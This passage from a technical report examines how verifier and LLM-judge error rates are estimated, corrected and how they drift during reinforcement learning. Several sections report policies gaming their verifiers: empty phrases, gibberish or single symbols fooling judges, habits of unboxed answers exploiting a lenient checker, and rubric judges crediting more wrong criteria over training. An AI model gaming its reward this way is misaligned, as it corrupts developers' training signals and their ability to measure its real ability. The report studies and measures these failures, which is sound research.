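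Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public benchmarks with 11 to 20 small judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. CARE's largest reduction in error was 26.8%, relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback, where judges assign scores. Relative to averaging those scores, the reduction was about 9%. One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of the six classification and preference datasets. The version for yes-or-no verdicts beat a majority vote on all six. The version for numerical scores was less reliable on these datasets. On SHP, a set of preferences between responses, its accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote.

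The same tests show how much a wrong independence assumption can reduce accuracy. On two datasets about which of two responses is better or safer, Dawid and Skene's method was right about 55% of the time, while a majority vote was right about 70%.

In one experiment close to the verifier problem, the judges compared empty responses, such as the words "Thought process:", with a reference answer. A majority vote accepted that phrase 67.4% of the time. CARE never accepted it or a lone semicolon, but it accepted the other four kinds of empty response 37–50% of the time. Every response in this test was wrong, so the test doesn't show how many correct responses CARE would reject.

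Kohli did not test CARE, but argues that methods like it face the same limit as other ways of combining votes. Zhao and colleagues compared CARE mainly with other aggregation methods and did not measure how far it fell short of independent judges. The two results are compatible, since CARE could improve on a majority vote and still recover only a small part of Kohli's gap. Both papers mainly measure whether the combined labels are right, so neither shows that the f and m of individual verifiers can be estimated accurately without gold labels.

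CARE's default rule for identifying quality is also risky during reinforcement learning. If the policy has learned to produce outputs that fool all the judges, the feature that fools them may vary more across outputs than correctness does. The rule would then wrongly identify that feature as quality. The human-labelled items could prevent this, but using them means relying on gold labels again.

### Disagreement as a guide to labelling

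Disagreement is more reliable for choosing which outputs people should label. In one experiment in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray ran a faulty and a strict verifier on 20 small programs, 16 of them wrong. The faulty verifier accepted all 20. The strict one, which also ran hidden tests, rejected exactly the 16 wrong ones, so the two disagreed on every program the faulty one had misjudged. Ray recommends inspecting such disagreements before training, then repairing the verifier and testing it on new cases, but notes that the strict verifier is only a stand-in for the truth.

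Disagreements between language models can also point to false positives. When Liu and colleagues built VerifierBench, people labelled about 5,000 outputs on which verdicts had differed between models or prompts. Most of these outputs were incorrect, and Liu and colleagues suggest that language-model judges may tend towards false positives. Gupta and Joshi repeat this interpretation in their survey.

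The finding doesn't establish such a tendency by itself, because it also depends on what share of all outputs were incorrect. Suppose two judges each have an f and an m of 10% and err independently. They disagree on 18% of correct outputs and 18% of incorrect ones. If 70% of all outputs are incorrect, so are 70% of the disputed ones, even though each judge is equally likely to err on correct and incorrect outputs. VerifierBench includes many very hard questions, on which models often fail. The finding also doesn't cover errors that the judges shared, because Liu and colleagues had removed the outputs on which the judges agreed.

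Still, on a pool like this one, a rule that rewards an output whenever at least one judge accepts it would mostly reward wrong outputs when the judges disagree.

Labelling the outputs on which two verifiers disagree is enough to show which one makes fewer mistakes on a given set of outputs. Suppose a deployed verifier and a second verifier disagree on 500 of 10,000 outputs. People label all 500 and find that the deployed verifier was wrong on 350 and the second on 150. The deployed verifier's error rate on the 10,000 outputs is exactly two percentage points higher, because the errors that both make cancel out in the comparison. To estimate either verifier's error rate, people also have to label a random sample of the outputs on which the verifiers agree.

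The deployed verifier's error rate is 3.5% plus the share of outputs that both verifiers misjudge. If people label 300 of the 9,500 agreements at random and find 6 errors, there are about 190 shared errors, and the error rate is about 5.4%. In that case, checking only the disagreements would miss more than a third of the deployed verifier's errors. If the 300 labels contain no errors, the rate is between 3.5% and about 4.4%, with 95% confidence in the upper limit. An auditor who needs f and m separately should sample the outputs that both verifiers accept separately from those that both reject, and apply the weights described earlier.

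A second verifier is most useful for finding the first one's errors when it fails on different outputs, even if it is less accurate. In Xin's audit, comparing the string normaliser with math-verify's LaTeX set-up would have flagged more than 90% of the normaliser's failures. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than the normaliser and far fewer than math-verify, but comparing it with the normaliser would have flagged almost none of the normaliser's failures. The cascade's crashes would have exposed the problem, provided the training code recorded them as missing verdicts rather than rejections.

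## How far can estimated error rates correct a score or a reward?

An auditor can use estimates of f and m to convert the acceptance rate in the training log into an estimate of the policy's true accuracy. This works well if the error rates fit the outputs being scored. A developer can also apply the same algebra to each reward during training. This can correct average rewards, but it doesn't show which outputs the verifier misjudged.

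### From acceptance rate to true accuracy

Solving the first section's identity a = f + Jθ for θ gives

θ = (a − f) / J

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimate*, named after a 1978 paper on medical screening. If a verifier with f = 20% and m = 10% (so J = 0.7) accepts 55% of a policy's outputs, the policy's true accuracy is (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.7, or 50%.

The raw score is too high here because wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections. The two cancel out when θ equals f/(f + m), which is 67% for this verifier. The raw score is too high when accuracy is below that level and too low when it is above. If the verifier accepts less than 20% of outputs, the estimate is negative. That can happen by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it means the measured f is too high for these outputs.

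When a policy is weak, a small error in the estimate of f can change the corrected accuracy a lot. For the first section's verifier (f = 2%, m = 10%), an acceptance rate of 6.4% corresponds to a true accuracy of 5%. If the auditor had estimated f at 4%, the corrected accuracy would be 2.8%.

### How many labels the correction needs

Suppose the verifier scores N outputs, and the auditor estimates f from n₀ incorrect outputs and m from n₁ correct ones. The variance of the estimate is approximately

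variance = [a(1 − a)/N + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀ + θ²m(1 − m)/n₁] / J²

The first term shrinks as the verifier scores more outputs, which is easy to do. The other two shrink only with more gold labels. Because the variance is divided by J², it quadruples if J falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the uncertainty in the numerator stays the same. In the example above, 10,000 scored outputs and 200 labels of each kind give a standard error of 2.6 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 45% to 55%, which would barely narrow if the verifier scored a million outputs instead.

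Lee and colleagues base their confidence interval on this formula. To make it reliable for small samples, they add one right and one wrong imaginary verdict to each group of labelled outputs, and about two of each verdict to the scored outputs. In simulations with f = 30%, m = 10% and 200 labels, the interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. An interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except when the true accuracy was near the value at which the two kinds of error cancel.

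They also derive how to divide the labels when both error rates are small:

n₀/n₁ ≈ (1/a − 1) × √(f/m)

For the weak policy above, this means about 6.5 incorrect outputs for every correct one, whereas a random sample would contain 19. The rule is hard to follow exactly because nobody knows whether an output is correct until it is labelled. An auditor can find more correct outputs by sampling accepted outputs at a higher rate, but then has to weight the labels to avoid verification bias.

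Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval shorter than 0.1, with f = 30%, m = 10% and an acceptance rate of 30%. However, their formula gives an interval from 0 to 0.13 with 100 labels of each kind, and getting below 0.1 takes nearly 200 of each. The example is also unusually easy because the corrected accuracy is exactly zero, so the half of the interval that would fall below zero is cut off. If the same verifier accepted 50% of outputs, the corrected accuracy would be 33%, and an interval of length 0.1 would take about 880 labels split equally between the two kinds, or about 750 with their allocation rule.

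An auditor could instead ignore the verifier and label a random sample of the policy's outputs. In the example with J = 0.7, 400 such labels give a standard error of 2.5 points, slightly smaller than the correction gives with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than direct labeling. If f and m are equal, J has to be above 0.71 when true accuracy is 50%, and higher still at any other accuracy. At a J of 0.9, the correction is more precise for any true accuracy between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough for the correction to beat direct labeling, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

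### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses the gold labels only to learn f and m. If the labelled outputs are a random sample from the policy under study, they also carry direct information about its accuracy. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses that information. It starts from the acceptance rate and subtracts the verifier's average overstatement in the labelled sample:

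θ = a − (share wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected)

If the verifier wrongly accepts 40 of 400 labelled outputs and wrongly rejects 20, it overstates accuracy by 5 percentage points, so an acceptance rate of 55% corrects to an accuracy of 50%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the accuracy in the labelled sample and uses the verifier only to adjust for an unrepresentative draw:

θ = labelled accuracy + λ × (a − acceptance rate in the labelled sample)

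As the verifier becomes less informative and J approaches zero, the best weight λ also approaches zero, and the estimate becomes the plain average of the gold labels. A useless verifier therefore does no harm here, whereas it makes the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula zero.

The table gives the standard errors implied by the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It assumes 400 random labels, a true accuracy of 50% and a very large number of scored outputs.

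| Standard error, percentage points | f = 2%, m = 10% (J = 0.88) | f = 20%, m = 10% (J = 0.7) | f = 40%, m = 40% (J = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.3 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| PPI | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| PPI++ | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI's variance is never higher than Rogan–Gladen's, and that no standard estimator beats a well-tuned PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts. They tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, labelling only a tenth of 414 to 494 comparisons. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. PPI++ gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while Rogan–Gladen's were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which covers most of the possible range.

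### Reusing error rates for another model or checkpoint

Rogan–Gladen's one advantage over PPI is that the labelled outputs can come from a different policy. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the labelled and scored outputs differ in their share of correct ones, provided f and m are the same for both. PPI is biased in that situation, and so is the two-strata estimate from precision and the false-omission rate.

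Measuring f and m once may not be enough to correct every later checkpoint. Suppose an auditor labels outputs from an early checkpoint and finds f = 20%, m = 10% and a true accuracy of 50%. By a later checkpoint, the acceptance rate has risen from 55% to 62%. The table shows two explanations that fit this rise equally well.

| | True accuracy now | Rogan–Gladen, old rates | PPI, old labels | Two strata, old labels |
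|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy improved, f and m unchanged | 60% | 60% | 57% | 55% |
| Policy did not improve, f rose to 34% | 50% | 60% | 57% | 55% |

Rogan–Gladen is the only method that gives the right answer in the first case, but it is the furthest off in the second, where the ten-point gain it estimates consists entirely of new false positives. New labels on outputs from the later checkpoint would distinguish the two cases.

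Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when two models share one set of error rates. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark. A judge, Gemma 4 31B, read their reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. On biology questions, the judge's J was 0.53 for Qwen's answers and 0.18 for Gemma 3's, mainly because it rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but 2.5% of Qwen's.

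| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | |
| Raw scores | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| PPI++, same total number of labels as the shared correction | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |

The gap between the two models' raw scores already had the wrong sign, so the shared correction did not reverse it, although Fiedler describes the correction as a sign reversal. When two models share the same rates, f cancels and the estimated gap is the raw gap divided by J. Because J is between 0 and 1, dividing by it enlarges the gap without changing its sign, and here the gap nearly doubled. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ recovered the right sign,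 though it overstated the lead.

The mathematics questions show that a shared correction can fail even when a judge has similar values of J for both models. J was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen, a difference well within the margin of error. The two models were practically tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

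Fiedler derives the bias from reused rates. In this report's notation, if f and m have changed by Δf and Δm since the audit,

bias = [(1 − θ)Δf − θΔm] / J

where J is the old value. In the checkpoint example this is 0.5 × 14% / 0.7, the spurious ten points. For the same verifier and accuracy, a rise in f of only 3 points would add about 2 points to the estimate, as much as many reported improvements between checkpoints.

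Two checkpoints of one training run may resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do, but training favours outputs that the verifier accepts, so any change in f is likely to make progress look larger. (The next section covers the evidence that rates change within a run.) Old rates are therefore adequate for a rough reading of the log, but showing that one checkpoint is better than another requires gold labels from both. With 400 labels per checkpoint and the PPI++ standard error of 1.8 points, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the samples are independent, so the method can establish only gains of about 5 points or more. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints usually reduces this standard error.

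### Correcting each reward

Cai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to individual rewards. Their *backward correction* replaces each reward r, which is 1 or 0, with

(r − f) / J

With f = 20% and m = 10%, an accepted output gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. A correct output is accepted 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. An incorrect output averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give. But a wrongly accepted output still receives 1.14, more than before the correction. When J is small, the positive and negative rewards both become very large, and training gets noisier.

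The *forward correction* avoids the division. It weights the update for an accepted output by m and for a rejected one by m − 1, which are +0.1 and −0.9 in this example. The average weight is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for a correct output and 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7 for an incorrect one. In general, the average for an incorrect output is −J. The method needs only m, because the false-positive rate changes the size of the gap between correct and incorrect outputs but not which of them training favours. This helps with rule-based checkers, whose false positives are too rare to measure easily.

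The theory supports both corrections less strongly than it seems to. As the first section showed, the average gap in reward between correct and incorrect outputs is also J without any correction, so under the same assumptions the average update already points in the right direction, but is smaller. The forward correction only subtracts the constant 1 − m from every reward. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant doesn't affect the expected update in the basic algorithm, though it can matter once GRPO's clipping and other constraints are added.

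Standard GRPO would cancel both corrections, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The advantages in the first section's example, +1.73 and −0.58, stay the same whether the rewards are 1 and 0, 1.14 and −0.29, or +0.1 and −0.9. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out the division, and for the forward correction they also leave out the subtraction. With the forward correction, a group in which the verifier rejects all eight outputs makes all of them less likely, whereas in standard GRPO it would have no effect.

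### Estimating m during training

To keep m up to date, Cai and colleagues recheck a random tenth of the rejected outputs with TinyV, a small language model trained as a verifier, as described earlier. After each training step, they combine 90% of the previous estimate with 10% of the new one, which smooths out chance variation but also delays the response to a real change. (The formula in the paper's main text omits the accepted outputs from the denominator; the appendix has the correct version.)

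TinyV's errors carry over into the estimate. Suppose that the rule-based checker accepts 100 of 1,000 outputs, all correct, and that 10 of the 900 rejected outputs are also correct, so m is 9.1% (10 of 110). If TinyV accepts 9 of those 10 but also 5% of the 890 incorrect outputs, the estimated number of false negatives is about 54 instead of 10, and the estimated m is 35%. If the checker instead accepts 600 outputs, all correct, and 60 of the 400 rejected outputs are correct, the same TinyV error rates give an estimate of 10.6%, close to the true 9.1%. The method is therefore least reliable for weak policies, and measuring its error requires a small gold-labelled sample of the rechecked outputs.

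Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy on six benchmarks. In the "recheck only" condition, TinyV restored the reward of outputs it classified as correct, with no further correction.

| Average accuracy at the first attempt | Untrained | Rule-based rewards | Recheck only | Recheck and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
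| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method beat rule-based rewards by 1.4 to 2.4 points. With eight attempts per problem, the results were mixed, and two models did slightly worse than under rule-based rewards. Rechecking alone lowered first-attempt accuracy in three of the four models, which suggests that TinyV's own mistakes did some harm.

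It is unclear whether knowing m produced the gains. The corrected runs also dropped GRPO's usual normalisation, and no run in the main experiments dropped it while leaving the rewards uncorrected. In another test, Cai and colleagues gave the forward correction wrong values of m, between 10% and 30% when the true value was 20%, and its results hardly changed. They present this as robustness, but the same result would also be expected if the value of m mattered little.

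*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a related correction for the whole update. The corrected update is unbiased for Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. The correction is only approximate for ordinary GRPO, because an exact one would need the unobserved standard deviation of the true rewards. The algorithm uses an estimate instead, with a minimum value because the estimated variance can be negative.

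### When the wrong answers are the model's own

All these corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an output is correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a case where this assumption is badly wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key made from the model's own incorrect answers. An earlier study had used the same key and found that training still worked well, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" answers were correct. They removed those, leaving 12,769 problems.

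When half of the training problems had wrong answers, the forward correction and four other modified algorithms did about as well as plain GRPO. On MATH-500, all of them ended more than 3 points below training on clean data. Zhu and Kang did not test the algorithm from *Noise-corrected GRPO*, but they point out that it relies on the same assumptions.

J is close to 1 on problems with a right key, but on a problem with a wrong key the verifier rejects every correct answer, so m is 100% and J equals −f. The verifier also accepts the wrong answer in the key, which the model is already inclined to give. Even perfectly measured average rates would not help, because the correction applies the same two values to every problem and can't reverse the rewards on just half of them.

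This also explains why Cai and colleagues got good results in their own test of uneven errors. They set f at 20% and varied m from 5% to 45% depending on the answer's format, so J stayed positive, between 0.35 and 0.75. Training with the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.3% to 31.9%. Training without it lowered accuracy to 17.6%, although a positive J should have led to some improvement, so the theory doesn't fully account for this result either.

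*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) raises a more general objection, that error rates of this kind are hard to define when the wrong labels can be any of countless answers. The objection applies to faulty answer keys but not to a verifier's verdicts, which take only two values, so f and m always exist as averages. With a faulty key, the damage depends on which wrong answer the key contains and how often the policy gives it, so a correction would need separate error rates for each problem. Estimating those rates means finding out which reference answers are wrong, and a developer who knows that can fix the answers instead.

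## Do error rates measured before training still hold later?

A developer who audits the untrained policy may want to use the resulting values of f and m for the whole run. A fixed program gives an output the same verdict at step 800 as at step 0, and a frozen model judge does so on average. If their error rates drift, the policy's outputs must have changed.

### Three reasons why audit results change

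Some audit results change even when f and m stay the same. Precision rises with the policy's accuracy θ, as the first section showed, and so does the share of rejected outputs that are correct. With that section's verifier, an auditor who labels only rejected outputs finds about seventeen times as many verifier mistakes per label when θ is 50% as when it is 5%.

The error rates change when the policy produces a different mix of outputs. f is an average over kinds of incorrect output, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a verifier rejects every obvious error, accepts 20% of subtle errors, and accepts 90% of correct outputs. The table shows 10,000 outputs at the start of training and in two possible later states.

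| | Start | Obvious errors disappear | Subtle errors spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 2,000 | 9,200 | 2,000 |
| Obvious errors (0% accepted) | 7,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Subtle errors (20% accepted) | 400 | 400 | 4,000 |
| False positives | 80 | 80 | 800 |
| **f** | **1%** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Precision | 95.7% | 99.0% | 69.2% |

In both later states, f has risen from 1% to 10%, although the verifier accepts each kind of error at the same rate as before. In the middle column, the policy is much more accurate but makes as many subtle errors as at the start. The verifier still rewards 80 wrong outputs, and precision rises. In the right-hand column, the policy is no more accurate than at the start, and the verifier rewards ten times as many wrong outputs. Correcting the acceptance rate with the old f would overestimate accuracy by less than one percentage point in the middle column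 and by eight points in the right-hand one.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, measured an extreme case of this shift. They used the school-mathematics set GSM8K, where a solution succeeded only if its answer was both correct and boxed, and studied a component that checks only for the box. Before training, 16% of the failed solutions had a box, and afterwards 96% did. A box checker that made no mistakes would accept all of these, so its f, measured against full success, would rise from 16% to 96%. The policy's success rate more than doubled during training. Cieślak and Łubiński warn that a developer who mistakes such a result for a decline in the verifier, and retrains it on the new outputs, can make it worse.

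The reward can also change the mix directly. GRPO compares each output with its group, so on a given prompt, a kind of error tends to become more common as long as the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's outputs overall. At the start of the example, the verifier accepts 20% of subtle errors and 18.8% of all outputs. If every prompt had this mix, the first updates would make subtle errors slightly more common. But correct outputs would increase much more, so the overall acceptance rate would soon pass 20%, and further updates would make subtle errors less common.

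An error that the verifier accepts every time doesn't fall behind in this way. Consistent with this, Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a policy did not exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time. The damage depended on the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the untrained policy already used it.

### Stronger models make less obvious errors

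Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and then judge the solutions without seeing the reference answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's f, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, was 32% for solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, which largely rules out a difference in the problems as the explanation.

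Zhou and colleagues explain the change by the form the errors take. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their solutions easy for a judge to reject. Strong models tend to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Another language model searched the solutions for surface-level errors and found fewer in those by stronger models. The middle column of the example shows this change.

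The false-negative rate can also change. On problems that all the models could sometimes solve, verifiers accepted slightly more of the stronger models' correct solutions. But they often rejected correct solutions to hard problems. This was because they tended to solve each problem themselves and compare answers, and their own answers to hard problems were often wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same study found that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If training raises the hardest quarter's share of a policy's correct outputs from 2% to 15%, those problems alone add about six points to m.

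Rule-based checkers show a similar pattern. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), math-verify's recall averaged about 92% on answers from two models trained for long reasoning and was clearly higher on answers from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that the checker misjudges answers to some complex problems that only the stronger models solve.

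These comparisons show which way the rates may move, but not how far within one run. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B differ in size, family and training data, and probably differ more than two checkpoints of one policy do. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers also lacked the reference answer that most verifiers have during reinforcement learning.

### Judges that got worse during training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked judges during actual training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a language model judge marked as met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

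Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. They counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

| Wrong share of new credits | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

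In repeats of the medical run with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the wrong share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

This measure could rise even if f did not. If a policy gains credit correctly for 610 criteria and wrongly for 390 in one interval, the wrong share is 39%. If it later runs out of easy improvements and gains credit correctly for only 210, with the same 390 wrongly credited, the wrong share rises to 65%.

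Other results suggest that the weak judge's errors did become more common. The reward it gave kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. That can happen only if the judge wrongly credits more criteria or wrongly rejects fewer, and it had little room to reject fewer because it had wrongly rejected only 6.8% of the medical criteria before training. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

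Mahmoud and colleagues had also audited both judges on the untrained model's responses. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria, wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The paper calls the last two figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but the three add up to 100%, so they are shares of all judgements rather than f and m. If the untrained model met about 30% of the criteria, as other figures in the paper suggest, then 31% of GPT-4o-mini's credits were wrong before training, compared with 15% of GPT-OSS-120B's. During training, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's new credits that were wrong stayed close to 15%, while GPT-4o-mini's share ended at about twice its starting level. The audit identified the better judge, but readers could not tell from its figures that only the other one would get worse.

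The kinds of error hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly given credits into three groups: the judge accepted part of a criterion with several parts, inferred something that the response did not state, or accepted a loosely related claim. Each group made up about a third of the cases throughout training, for both judges. An audit before training could therefore have found all three kinds of error, but it would have underestimated how often the weak judge would make them. The evidence is limited because each configuration had only one run and the reference panel consists of language models that may share some of the judges' faults.

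### A sudden break at step 450

Huang and colleagues saw a more abrupt change when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. Math-verify checked each answer first, and a small language model rechecked those that Math-verify had rejected. Fine-tuning one such model for this task raised its precision on the rejected answers from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

At each saved checkpoint, GPT-4o judged the policy's answers to 1,000 sampled training problems. In a separate test on 200 answers, GPT-4o's labels agreed with human annotators' labels with a kappa of 0.93. Near step 450, the reward from the fine-tuned judge jumped, but the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts did not. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and training eventually collapsed. The reward stayed close to GPT-4o's when the judge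 was the original model or when math-verify was used alone.

Before the break, the run with the fine-tuned judge scored about as well as the run with the original judge. Its best checkpoint averaged 58.1% on six benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the original judge and 55.1% for math-verify alone. An auditor who stopped checking at step 400 would have had no reason to prefer the original judge.

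Testing for the policy's later tricks might not have helped either. Huang and colleagues afterwards tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on several judges. Gibberish fooled the original judge in 20.8% of cases and the fine-tuned judge in 10.6%, although only the fine-tuned judge had failed in training. Empty symbols fooled the fine-tuned judge somewhat more often, at 29.5% against 23.6% for the original. These differences don't explain why only the run with the fine-tuned judge collapsed. The comparison also appears to rest on one run per judge, so chance may partly explain the different outcomes.

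A judge can also become less reliable in image generation. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), the correlation between a frozen judge's scores and an external panel's fell sharply as the policy moved away from its starting point. The researchers then updated the judge before each of five 2,000-step rounds, using labels from the judge itself. Each update helped only briefly, and the highest correlation within a round fell from 0.50 to 0.19 across the rounds.

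### Leaky tests that stayed equally leaky

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports much more stable errors. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B for 400 steps on 250 MBPP programming tasks, with five runs per condition. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in one condition and from a larger suite, with about a hundred per task, in the other. The author registered the main criteria before the runs and repeated the design with two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

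Before training, the untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task. The audit recorded how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger suite, which made them apparent false positives. It predicted where such errors would occur during training:

- On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were apparent false positives. On the other 173 tasks, 2.1% were.
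- The rank correlation between a task's audit score and its share of apparent false positives in training was 0.80. It was 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two models.
- Overall, 15.3% of the passing programs in the audit failed the larger suite. During training, the figure went from 14.5% in the first quarter of the run to 15.2% in the last.

The 8.82% false positive figure quoted in the first section is better read as a share of all programs than as a share of rewarded programs. The paper describes it both ways, but its other counts imply a total of 32,000 programs, and its 2,821 apparent false positives are 8.82% of that total. They are about 15% of the rewarded programs.

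The audit was less reliable for individual tasks. Programs written during training exposed faults in 74 tasks where the audit had found none. The audit drew too few samples per task to catch them, even though a median of 14 out of 16 samples passed the original tests. The audit is therefore safer for ranking tasks than for certifying any one of them.

A registered follow-up trained two of the models for 800 steps, with three runs per condition. It mainly measured how often every accepted program in a group was an apparent false positive, and this rate did not grow in either model. The test could reliably detect a rise of about 3.4 points over the run for DeepSeek-Coder, but it would have missed a four-point rise for Llama about 63% of the time, so the Llama result is much weaker.

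Only about half of the apparent false positives were wrong programs (45% and 63% in the other two models), so a fall in the larger suite's own mistakes could have masked a rise in real errors. But when the author repeated the trend analysis of the 400-step runs using only confirmed errors, any increase was at most about one point over the run.

GRPO's reward rule helps explain the stability. A wrong program that passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one, so both become more common while rejected programs become less common, and the ratio of wrong to correct stays roughly the same. The untrained models already produced most of the wrong results that the tests later rewarded, so training seems to have selected existing errors without teaching the models to look for new ones.

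However, f can change even if the share of rewarded programs that are wrong stays constant. For example, if that share is 15% throughout a run, no correct program is rejected, and accuracy rises from 35% to 41%, then f rises from 9.5% to 12.3%. Accuracy rose by about six points over 800 steps in the DeepSeek-Coder runs. Precision can also change while f stays constant.

### Which differences could explain the split?

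| Study | Verifier | Policy | Trusted reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Language models without a reference answer | 15 different models | Answer key | f of one verifier: 32% for a weak model, 83% for a strong one |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Language model with a rubric | 7 to 32 billion parameters | Three models, unanimous | Wrong new credits rose with the weak judge only |
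| Huang and colleagues | Rules, then a small language model | 7 billion parameters | GPT-4o | One judge's reward broke away near step 450 |
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Unit tests | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Larger test suite | Wrong share of rewarded programs stayed near 15% |

The trusted references probably don't account for the different results. A policy that learns to fool a judge may also fool a panel of judges, but that would hide a rise in errors, not create one. A panel could also become too strict as responses grow longer, though this is less of a concern because all three models must reject a criterion. The larger test suite would miss a rise only among programs that pass both sets of tests.

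A better explanation is that faults differ in how many prompts a policy can use them on. A judge that accepts answers meeting only half of a two-part criterion will do so on thousands of questions, so the policy can learn one habit and be rewarded for it on all of them. A gap in the tests for one programming task usually helps only with that task. In the leaky-tests study, all 55 confirmed errors from the most persistent gap were different programs, which suggests that the policy had not settled on a single trick.

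This distinction is different from the one between model judges and programs. The default checker in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) is a rule-based mathematics program that looks for a boxed answer and, if there is none, accepts the last number in the response. A policy can exploit that fault on every prompt, and some policies stopped boxing their answers. In two of three Qwen3-4B runs with an extra reward for length, accuracy under a strict checker fell to 16.5% and 7.7%, while accuracy under the default checker remained high. Auditing the strict checker on the untrained model's outputs would have revealed little about how it would score these policies' outputs. Training with the strict checker as the reward removed the problem without lowering accuracy.

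A fault that can be exploited everywhere isn't enough to cause drift, though. GPT-OSS-120B made the same three kinds of mistake as GPT-4o-mini, but far less often, and the share of its new credits that were wrong did not grow. By the rule given earlier, a policy gains little from a habit the judge rewards only occasionally.

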